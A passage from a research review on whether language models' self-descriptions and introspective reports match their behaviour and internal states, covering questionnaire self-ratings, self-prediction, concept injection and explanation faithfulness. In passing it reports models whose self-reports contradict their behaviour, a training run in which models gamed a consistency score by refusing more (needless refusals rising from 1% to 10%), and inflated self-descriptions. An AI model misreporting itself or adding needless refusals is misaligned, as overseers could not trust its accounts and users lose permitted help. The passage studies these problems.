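To measure behaviour, Contreras ran 20 prompts resembling ordinary user requests five times on each of the 25 models, producing 2,500 responses. Three LLM judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each scored every response except those from their own developer's models, and 151 people rated 300 of the responses. The table shows how the models' average scores correlate, with 95% intervals for the correlation between self-ratings and human ratings. The last column gives the highest correlation between those two that noise in the ratings would allow.

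| Factor | Self and people | Self and judges | People and judges | Ceiling for self and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Deference | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Boldness | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
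| Average | 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.18) | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

People and judges largely agreed about how the models behave, and the models' own accounts matched neither. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model. People rated it 1.92 standard deviations more guarded than average, which put it near the top of the group. (A standard deviation is a measure of typical spread.)

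### The reliability ceiling

Raters often disagreed about a response, and each model's human score rests on a median of only 37 ratings. This kind of noise lowers correlations, so even a model with perfect self-knowledge would not reach 1. If rₓ is the reliability of the self-ratings and rᵧ the reliability of the human ratings, the highest correlation to expect is

√(rₓ × rᵧ).

Contreras estimated rᵧ by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two random halves, correlating the halves across the 25 models, and correcting for the extra noise from using only half the ratings. For guardedness, rₓ is 0.975 and rᵧ is 0.62, which gives a ceiling of 0.78.

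A correlation of 0.09 is very low relative to ceilings that average about 0.65. Even the top of the interval for the average, 0.18, is less than a third of the average ceiling. The judges' average of 0.51 confirms that the human ratings contain a signal that another measure can detect.

The estimates for individual factors are much less certain. For boldness, the interval runs up to 0.47, two-thirds of the ceiling, so the models' self-ratings may be fairly accurate. The same goes for responsiveness. Contreras calculates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The study used 25, and they are not fully independent because some developers contributed several.

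Guardedness is the clearest failure, since the upper end of its interval is 0.16, far below its ceiling. However, on the four prompts meant to bring out caution, self-ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.35, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.62. Models might describe their caution better in situations that call for it, but four prompts are too few to support that conclusion.

### Verbosity

Verbosity is the exception, at 71% of its ceiling. The interval includes zero, but when Contreras compared the models on each prompt separately, the correlation was positive for 13 of the 20 prompts and averaged 0.22, which supports a real link.

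Self-rated verbosity correlated only 0.12 with the number of words a model produced. The name is partly to blame, since the items mostly concern unrequested additions, which can appear in short answers too. The self-ratings predicted disclaimers (0.26) and offers to continue (0.35) somewhat better, so they may weakly reflect a model's habit of adding extras but not how much it writes.

A tendency to agree with any statement could also explain this result, because agreeing raises a model's verbosity score on nearly all the items left in this scale. The factor also depends heavily on one developer's models. When Contreras removed OpenAI's four models and repeated the analysis, the similarity between the new verbosity factor and the original was 0.61. Researchers normally require 0.95 to call two factors equivalent.

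The judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Contreras takes this as an example of LLM judges' known tendency to respond to length, but much of the gap could be noise in the human ratings. Those ratings have a reliability of 0.31, so they could not be expected to correlate above √0.31, or 0.56, with anything, and 0.44 is 79% of that ceiling. The judges also rated more than eight times as many responses as people did, and Contreras counted the words in the same responses the judges rated. Length may therefore affect people's verbosity ratings almost as much as it affects the judges'.

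### Self-ratings and LLM judges

The responsiveness scores are more worrying. Self-ratings agreed with the LLM judges at 0.53 but with people at only 0.18, even though people and the judges agreed with each other at 0.59. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against LLM judges would have concluded that it worked.

That check would be circular if the models' self-descriptions and the judges' ratings both reflect a standard that the models learned in training, such as what a helpful assistant sounds like. Using several judges would not help if they all share that standard. Desai and colleagues found a related problem in benchmarks, which ranked models more similarly when they used the same judge.

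The correlation between models' self-ratings and judges' ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.67 when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. The agreement therefore doesn't seem to come from models that call themselves responsive writing long, neatly formatted answers that judges like. If the models and judges share a standard, it concerns something harder to count than these features. The correlation between self-ratings and people's ratings was still only 0.30.

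Contreras calls the pattern "suggestive, not established", and the statistics justify the caution. Suppose a single quality, real responsiveness, lay behind all three measures, and they reflected it with strengths s (self-ratings), p (people) and j (judges), each between 0 and 1. Their correlations would then be sp, sj and pj. Since j² is at most 1,

sp ≥ (sj)(pj).

The correlation between self-ratings and human ratings should therefore be at least the product of the other two correlations, which is about 0.32 using unrounded figures. The observed correlation is 0.18, which is 0.14 too low. But the 95% interval for this difference runs from −0.36 to 0.07, so a single shared quality remains possible. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was significant when tested directly (p = 0.042), but would not have been after correcting for tests of all five factors. Noise in the human ratings also accounts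 for some of the difference.

An earlier version of the paper formally rejected the single-quality explanation, but Contreras had forgotten to reverse the scores of items that run against their factor. After the correction, the results only suggest that the explanation is wrong. The error was large enough that the old guardedness scores correlated at −0.42 with the corrected ones.

### Format, option order and context

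The high stability of the scores comes from repeating identical prompts. When models chose between responses to a situation instead of rating statements, their ranking on the same characteristics was unrelated to their ranking from the self-ratings, with an average correlation of −0.07. Some of the gap between self-ratings and behaviour may therefore come from the difference between answering surveys and chatting.

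The order of the answer options can also affect a model's answers. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave models a 120-item Big Five test three times. With an unchanged prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same answer all three times on 86.67% of the items. When the order of the options changed between runs, agreement fell to 11.67%, and rewording the options had the same effect. Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation raised agreement under reordering to 59.17%, but also changed the model's personality profile. GPT-3.5-Turbo is long obsolete, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to current models. Still, a stability test that uses only one option order can't detect this weakness.

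Context can also make self-ratings look more predictive than they are. Kocielnik and colleagues replaced broad traits with questions about the specific behaviour they were going to test, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in a card game. They varied the settings of 11 models and checked whether each model's behaviour changed along with its self-ratings. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation over three tasks was 0.40, close to what psychologists find for people's intentions. Big Five scores predicted nothing under the same conditions. (The 0.40 leaves out a fourth task, on implicit bias, where the correlation was −0.59. The more firmly a model said it intended to avoid stereotypes, the more of them it produced.)

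They then put the questions and the task in separate conversations. For sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The self-ratings stayed fairly stable but the behaviour changed, so answering the questions had probably influenced the behaviour. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. In that task, the self-ratings concerned attitudes to expressing confidence accurately, and the behaviour was how consistent the model's stated confidence stayed when it reviewed its answers. This result is the best evidence in these studies that a model's self-ratings can predict some of its behaviour in a later conversation where it can't see them.

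### Numeric ratings of internal states

Some researchers ask the model for a numerical rating of its current state instead of its habits. No behaviour can be compared directly with such a rating, so *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compares it with the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The study covers happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight small models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

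The researchers built a probe for each state. For the happiness probe, they had a model answer neutral questions while acting happy and while acting sad, then found the direction in the activations that separated the two sets of answers. The further the activations lie in that direction, the higher the probe score. They then generated 100 ten-turn conversations per model and asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9 after every turn. They did not keep the question or the rating in the conversation.

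The ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores from before the question. Over ten turns, the models' ratings of their happiness, interest and focus rose on average while the corresponding probe scores fell. Even where a rating and an earlier probe score were clearly related, the probe score explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings. Probe scores taken after the question, as the model starts its answer, explained 13.6%.

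The question itself shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same position after an ordinary user message. A question unrelated to feelings, about the length of the previous response, shifted them just as much.

Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking for a rating disturbs the state being rated, which may be too strong. They built the probes from ordinary prose, and a model about to output a single digit may have unusual activations for reasons unrelated to mood. The closer match between probe and rating after the question is also partly suspect, because the probe then measures the same computation that produces the rating. Whether or not the question disturbs the state, the rating is a poor guide to the state before the question, which is what researchers want to know.

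Martorell and Bianchi steered the models by adding the probe's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model answered the rating question. Ratings moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the state. This is causal evidence that the ratings depend on something inside the model, but it is less clear how much the effect is specific to the particular state. In the two models where Martorell and Bianchi also tried 20 random directions of the same size, only four of the eight probe effects were larger than all the random ones.

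The ratings were not specific either. A rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in nine of the 32 combinations, compared with the eight expected by chance. A finer test found a slight preference for the right probe. A model's rating of its own state was also almost as closely related to its rating of the user's state as to its rating of "the assistant". The match between ratings and earlier probe scores did not improve with model size, but the largest model in the study is small by current standards.

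### How training shapes self-descriptions

If self-ratings predict so little, it is puzzling that they are so stable. Contreras suggests that models learn a coherent way of presenting themselves during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, divide this into two mechanisms:

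- *Persona installation* adds a warm, engaged self-description, so that the model agrees with statements such as "even little things can make me happy".
- *Attribution gating* stops the model from claiming distress, loss of control or a desire for power for itself, although it will still attribute them to a person it is simulating.

Plisiecki and colleagues tested the theory with a 48-item questionnaire on 206 models, of which 183 gave enough valid answers to score. The sample included versions of 67 models from before and after post-training. On a scale from 0 to 1, post-training raised the warm self-description by 0.20 on average. The score rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, and the average rose for each of the 11 organisations. This is good evidence for persona installation, but the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the format, because models without post-training can't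 follow a chat format and the team forced them to output a number.

The support for gating is weaker. On average, post-training slightly raised claims of distress and similar states, by 0.04, rather than lowering them. Larger models made fewer such claims, but only after post-training (the correlation between size and score was −0.42). Plisiecki and colleagues had not predicted this pattern and want to see it confirmed on new models. Some individual cases are striking, such as a Qwen model whose score fell from 0.47 to 0.08 after post-training.

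Plisiecki and colleagues also argue for gating from the difference between what models claim for themselves and for others. In an earlier test of 41 models, the quarter least likely to claim distress endorsed such items at 0.19 for themselves and 0.47 for a simulated person. These models can therefore produce the claims, but a model that had no distress and reported this accurately would show the same difference. Plisiecki and colleagues did not measure behaviour and leave open whether gating changes anything besides the answers.

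## Predicting one's own behaviour and reporting internal states

A model's claims about its broad habits are hard to check against its behaviour. A claim about how it would respond to one particular prompt is easier to check, because a researcher can give it that prompt in a new conversation. Models can learn to make such predictions fairly well, but a correct prediction may not require self-knowledge.

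### Self-prediction

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced a widely used version of this test. A model might see the sequence 1, 4, 6 and have to say whether the next number it would write is odd or even. In a separate conversation, it continues the sequence with randomness switched off. Write f(x) for the model's actual output on prompt x, g for the property in question and p(x) for the model's prediction. Over N prompts, the self-prediction score is the share of correct predictions:

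(1/N) Σᵢ 1[p(xᵢ) = g(f(xᵢ))].

The bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 if not. Tests of hypothetical consistency ask a model for its output, which it could produce by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked" and answering the prompt. Binder and colleagues instead ask for a property of the output, such as its second character. They also allow no chain of thought, in which a model could write out its answer and read the property off it.

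A high score can mean little, because a model that continues 80% of sequences with an even number can score 0.8 by always predicting "even". Before any special training, the models did about as well as such a constant guess. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on datasets not used in training. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The trained model beat the constant guess on some properties but not on others, such as the third word of its output.

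In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) calculate a skill score by subtracting the score of the best constant guess from the model's score, so always predicting the most common outcome earns 0. Recent models score above 0 but still make simple mistakes in predicting their own behaviour. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a maths problem correctly and predicted that a short misleading addition wouldn't change their answers. It changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten.

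### Outside predictors

The main confound in testing self-prediction is that anyone who reads the prompt might predict the model's answer equally well. Most capable models answer easy questions correctly, so a model that predicts its own correct answer has shown only that it knows the answer. The interesting claim is that models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer with the same text lacks.

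Binder and colleagues define introspection as a model correctly reporting a fact about itself that a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not report correctly. To test for this, they trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 3.1-70B's behaviour, using as many examples of that behaviour as Llama itself had received. Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is the more capable model.

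In a second experiment, they took a model that had learned to predict itself and trained it to behave differently, without giving it any new examples of predictions. Its predictions changed to fit the new behaviour. A model that had only memorised facts about its old behaviour would have got these predictions wrong.

Llama's advantage over GPT-4o in predicting Llama's answers has other possible explanations. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than another model does because the two had different training data or generalise differently. GPT-4o also had to learn Llama's answers from questions addressed to "you", which may have biased it towards giving its own answers.

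Even if the advantage is real, it may be limited to what the model will answer and not extend to why. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model silently computes its answer and then extracts the property it was asked to predict. This would count as privileged access, because GPT-4o can't run Llama's computation. The method also failed on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story.

The own-model advantage also does not appear reliably. Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict how often an edit would change an answer, then had them predict each other's behaviour. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. An own-model advantage appeared when they paired Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B, so the result seems to depend on which models researchers compare and how capable they are.

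In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) compared models in a similar way on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Comşa and Shanahan had earlier counted it as introspection when a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues object that someone who learns from a thermometer that they have a fever has not introspected. They propose that introspection must give more reliable information about internal states than any process that is available to a third party and uses the same amount of computation or less.

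In one experiment, four GPT and Gemini models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They then judged the temperature of sentences written by themselves and by each other. They did no better than chance in either case, and were no more accurate about their own sentences than about other models' sentences.

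The first result is strong evidence that these reports follow the style of the sentence. The second is weaker, because a test on which all scores are at chance can't reveal much about who has an advantage. It is also odd to expect a model to report its temperature, since temperature takes effect only after the network has computed its scores for the next word.

### Trained-in preferences

The best positive evidence comes from a study in which the researchers knew what the right report was. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two options of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, is shopping for a condo. The options differ on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute has a random weight wᵢ between −100 and 100. With aᵢ as the value of an attribute on a common scale,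 the character picks the option with the higher total

Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ.

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without showing the models the attribute weights behind those choices. They then used new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, which correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table shows how well these reports correlated with the learned weights.

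| Reports from | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Model also trained on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, they trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had.

Common sense can't explain these results, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The original models, which could rely only on common sense, did little or no better than chance. The models also couldn't infer their preferences from earlier choices, because they made choices and reported preferences in separate conversations.

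The study does not quite establish privileged access. An outsider with the same 50 choices could estimate the weights by ordinary statistics, as Plunkett and colleagues did with the models' own choices. Binder and colleagues' definition gives the outsider the training data, so the reports might not meet it. The training may also have taught the models how to choose for Macbeth and, separately, how to describe Macbeth's taste. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. The correlation of 0.54 also means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the real weights.

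### Concept injection

Researchers can also create a known internal state directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations in response to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is a vector that represents dust. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected one. To count as introspective awareness, the report has to meet four criteria:

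- *Accuracy* means that the description is true.
- *Grounding* means that the description depends on the state and would change if the state did. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to is accurate but not grounded.
- *Internality* means that this influence does not pass through the model's own output. A model that rereads its strange sentences and concludes that something is wrong fails this criterion.
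- *Metacognitive representation* means that the model registers the state as its own before it puts the state into words. With "love" injected, a model might begin "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because that is now the likeliest word.

A trial succeeded if the model said it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

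The successes meet the first three criteria well. Lindsey knew which concept was present, the injection changed the answer, and the model reported the injection before writing anything that could reveal it. The evidence for the fourth is indirect, as Lindsey acknowledges. A vector for dust should make a model more likely to say "dust", but there is no obvious reason it should make the model say it has noticed something, unless some intermediate step registers the injection.

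### Input-only controls

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that this and similar research has not shown introspection in a strong sense. For them, the report must require privileged access, meaning that nobody could produce it from the input alone, and it must involve second-order computation, in which the model represents facts about its own representations instead of just using them. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size would detect many injections, but few people would say it monitors its own states.

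Singh and colleagues began with a method by Ji-An and colleagues, who had divided sentences about everyday conduct into two classes according to a model's activations. After seeing some labelled examples, the model classified new sentences better than chance, apparently by using its activations. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of the input words, taken before the model processed them further. When the classes came from the main direction of variation in the activations, this classifier matched or beat the model.

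In another version, the classes came from a probe for unethical conduct. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so its direction in the activations had no connection to meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger class. It had probably succeeded earlier by using what the sentences in each class had in common.

A study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had the same weakness. Models were given a prompt that contradicted a fact and classified the strength of their own belief in that fact as one of three levels. Llama 3-70B chose the right level 46% of the time and Gemma 3-27B 48%. A classifier that saw only two words, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% and 57% of the time, respectively. These results show that the tasks didn't require models to access their internal states, but not that the models lack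 such access.

Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were always true together. They separated the two with a third condition, which left the model's activations unaltered but used a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with a concept.

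On ordinary trials, Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they also often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. The answer format partly forced this mistake, because the models had to choose between "injection" and "no injection", and neither describes an obsessive prompt.

A fairer version of the test added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer. Llama performed near chance and tended to report altered activations, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma 3-27B also failed. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to anything irregular could explain the detections. They could not test Claude, because its activations are not accessible outside Anthropic, so Claude may still be able to distinguish altered activations from a manipulated prompt.

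### The bias towards "yes"

An even duller explanation is that an injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Trials without an injection don't rule this out. A standard measure of how well a model tells the two kinds of trial apart is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where H is the true positive rate, F is the false positive rate and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that always says "yes" gets 0. But if the injection itself pushes the model towards "yes", H is larger than F and the model gets credit for detection. To catch this, researchers have to inject concepts while asking unrelated questions.

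Lindsey did so, using questions to which Claude normally answers "no", and the injections did not produce more "yes" answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hahami and colleagues had earlier found a different result in other models, where a general shift towards "yes" answers accounted for part of the apparent detection in yes-or-no tests.

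In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a stricter procedure. They injected a concept while the model processed the first turn of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the model could only use what it had stored from that turn. By default, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

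On factual questions with clear answers, injections changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. On questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the shift reached 25.8 points. With some prompts, this shift was larger than the one on the question about injection. The easy questions were therefore a weak control, because a model's answer is hard to change when it is certain. Some of the 39.9% may reflect injections making the model more likely to say "yes" when it is unsure.

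The identification results are harder to explain by a general push towards "yes", which would carry no information about which concept was present. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a list of nine concepts, its internal scores picked out "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". Under the best prompt, the scores carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept.

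They also found that the signal was strong in the later layers and faded in the last two or three, so a model may hold information that never reaches its answer. But detection depended so heavily on the prompt that the choice of prompt could make the same ability look large or absent. A vague question preceded by meaningless filler text gave 84% accuracy, the best result for this model. In Llama 3.3-70B, the document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

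Zou and colleagues used a task that could not be answered "yes". They showed three smaller models ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which label was affected. They scored only the first word of the answer, so they needed no LLM judge and the model couldn't draw on text it had already written. The models named the right label in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the labels. Injecting a random vector of the same size did not have this effect.

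They traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between words. One group affects whether the models report any change, and the other helps select the position. When they redirected the second group's attention to a different word, the models most often named that word instead.

This is good evidence against a simple bias towards answering "yes", and it shows that the reports depend on a specific internal event. It answers Singh and colleagues less directly, because the models did not have to distinguish an injection from a strange prompt. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal irregularity is introspection under Lindsey's criteria, so part of the dispute is about what "introspection" means. Their accuracy figures are best cases, because they kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in preliminary tests.

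*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the most negative result, from eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered a model's computation while it worked on ordinary benchmark questions and asked it whether anything had changed. The controls included runs with no alteration, random alterations meant to do equal damage, and a copy of the model that saw only the visible output. In the main set of trials, the probability that a report ranked a real alteration above a sham one was 0.5007, almost exactly chance.

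Two further checks make this null result informative. A model trained to report alterations correctly classified all 200 trials of a similar test, so the procedure can detect the ability when it exists. A probe of the activations detected alterations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in the two models Ferrara examined this way, so the activations contained information that the models didn't report. One Qwen model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, yet its stated confidence separated real alterations from sham ones with a probability of 0.647.

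Ferrara's models are about as large as Zou and colleagues', so size can't explain why only one study found an ability. Zou and colleagues tuned the layer, strength and concepts for success and asked the models to choose among ten positions. Ferrara asked a yes-or-no question about less familiar kinds of change. Small open models can apparently report some injections under favourable conditions, but an auditor could not rely on them to notice an arbitrary change.

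### Training descriptions to match behaviour

If models don't describe themselves well by default, developers can train them to. In their position paper, Pres and colleagues distinguish changing the description to fit the behaviour from changing the behaviour to fit the description. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Self-CTRL*. They had the model describe its behaviour in one conversation and act in another, and used reinforcement learning to raise the consistency score for the pair.

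Their first experiment used 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. A model learned to generate flips for all of them but to state the probabilities for only 50. For 40 of the others, Pres and colleagues rewarded it for stating a probability that made its own flips likely. They measured agreement with R², which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for always stating the average, and negative for anything worse. R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On the last ten coins, which this training left out, it reached 0.64, about the same as for a model trained on the true probabilities of the other 90.

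Unlike most settings, the coins have true probabilities against which the model's statements can be checked. The model could have raised its score by stating 50% for every coin and changing its flips to match, but its statements would then no longer have matched the true probabilities. They matched the true probabilities with an R² of 0.63 on the last ten coins, almost as well as they matched the model's flips, so its descriptions really had improved.

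In the second experiment, Llama 3.1-8B wrote short rules for how it handled types of request, such as those that promote discrimination, and a panel of LLM judges scored whether its responses followed the rules. A model can also score well on this measure trivially, for example by writing that it refuses every request and then doing so. In early attempts, models often converged on the principle "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour. Pres and colleagues therefore required the model to state what it would and would not write, and added a reward for not refusing needlessly.

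To find out whether the rules were informative, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash predict whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the rule. The simulatability gain is

(accuracy with the rule − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If Gemini is right 70% of the time without the rule, a gain of 0.8 means it is right 94% of the time with it. Before training, the gain was −0.09, so the rules made Gemini slightly less accurate. Training the descriptions raised the gain to 0.81.

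In another test, Gemini wrote new requests that the model should refuse under its rule. The model refused 36% of them before this training and 92% after it. That result is easier to inflate, because if a rule mentions only flagrant requests, Gemini will write flagrant ones. The gain of 0.81 is better evidence, since Gemini wrote those 400 requests independently of the rules.

Training the behaviour instead raised the judges' consistency score and cut the share of harmful requests that got past the model's refusals from 15% to 0.5%. But the simulatability gain was −0.29, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. A model can therefore score well on consistency by changing its behaviour, without describing itself any better.

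Gemini revealed the problem here only because the rules remained vague. Suppose a model learned to refuse a request if and only if it contained the word "bomb", and described that rule accurately. It would score perfectly on consistency and simulatability. The description would be useful to an auditor, but the high scores would reflect a crude policy that is easy to describe. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discourage effective behaviour that is hard to put into words, although the models' scores on a general knowledge test stayed within about two points of their original values. To distinguish better self-description from simpler behaviour, researchers need to compare the behaviour before and after training, or test the new descriptions against a record of the old behaviour.

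For most of their tasks, Zeng and colleagues recorded how each model behaved before training and rewarded it for predicting that record, so it gained nothing by changing its behaviour. Average skill rose for Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on datasets held out of training. The skill score gives no credit for predicting uniform behaviour, since a constant guess would predict it perfectly. Still, Qwen's success at predicting Llama suggests that much of what the models learned was how language models behave in general.

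### Whether report and behaviour share a mechanism

All of these scores compare outputs, so they can't show whether a correct report comes from the process it describes. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for this link between report and process in models trained on characters' preferences, as in Plunkett and colleagues' study. They trained Qwen3-32B on choices alone, with no training on reports, and saved versions of it during training. An early version's preferences correlated 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its own preferences. In a later version, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, so accurate reporting appeared long after accurate choosing.

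Atkinson and colleagues then taught each version new characters, one at a time, using small add-on sets of weights called adapters. This gave them 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two sets of estimates by cosine similarity. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference.

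In the models that reported accurately, choosing and reporting both relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate models, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49, perhaps too late for the reporting process to use the information. An intervention by Atkinson and colleagues supported this explanation. When they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the other, the accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

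The method does not require anyone to understand the report, so it might eventually help with claims that nobody can check, but it is a long way from that. The preferences were simple weighted sums of five attributes, and the analysis covered adapters rather than whole models. In the main comparison, all the accurate reporters came from the late version and all the inaccurate ones from the early version, so some of the difference may reflect the versions.

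The two groups' scores also overlap, so the method can distinguish the groups but cannot reliably classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues treat high similarity as evidence of accurate reporting, but they do not treat low similarity as evidence against it. They suggest that a model that reports accurately but has low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", a model whose account of itself is true but does not come from the process it describes.

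## Whether explanations mention the words that changed the answer

A model that correctly predicts its own answer may still give the wrong reason for it. One way to check the reason is the counterfactual test, which Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues introduced in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). The umbrella case was an example. The test takes little compute and needs no access to the model's internals, but wordy explanations pass it too easily. The scores that researchers designed to replace it are also affected by length, but in different ways.

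### The counterfactual test

The test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researcher inserts a word, usually a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, and asks again in a new conversation.
3. If the answer has changed, the researcher searches the new explanation for the inserted word. An explanation that leaves it out counts as unfaithful.

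*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each outcome, both from Qwen2.5-72B. The model reads a text and decides whether a second sentence must be true, must be false or could be either. In the first example, a teacher warns her students about their behaviour in a museum, and the second sentence is "A teacher is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip." The model answers that it could be either. When "exultantly" is inserted before "enjoy", the model gives a 97.2% probability to "false". Its explanation passes because it mentions the inserted word, stating that telling students to be quiet contradicts the idea of them exultantly enjoying the trip.

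In the second example, an older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the model has to decide whether he is outdoors. It first gives a 99.8% probability to "could be either" and explains that he might be sweeping inside a building. When "the building" becomes "the greyish building", it gives a 93.8% probability to "true" and explains that sweeping the ground implies he is outdoors. The model uses the sweeping to support both answers, and its second explanation fails because it doesn't mention "greyish".

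The failure is good evidence that the explanation leaves something out, but weaker evidence that the stated reason is false. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an inserted word may shift a model's focus to another part of the text, so the sweeping could have produced the second answer. They expected such cases to be rare but did not test this. The pass is also weak evidence that the explanation is accurate, because anyone who read the first example could guess that "exultantly" mattered.

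Atanasova and colleagues applied the test to T5-base, a small model by current standards, which they had trained on human-written explanations. They inserted random words as well as text chosen by a second model, which was trained to find insertions likely to change the answer. For 31% to 59% of examples, depending on the dataset and the version of the model, they found an insertion that changed the answer but wasn't mentioned in the explanation. These figures depend on how thoroughly they searched, since one such insertion is enough for an example to count as a failure, and they warn against reading the figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness.

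Siegel and colleagues use a version that does not grow with the number of insertions. Let Dᵢ be 1 if insertion i changed the answer and 0 if not, and let Eᵢ be 1 if the new explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if not. The score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention:

CT = Σᵢ EᵢDᵢ / Σᵢ Dᵢ.

### Copying the question

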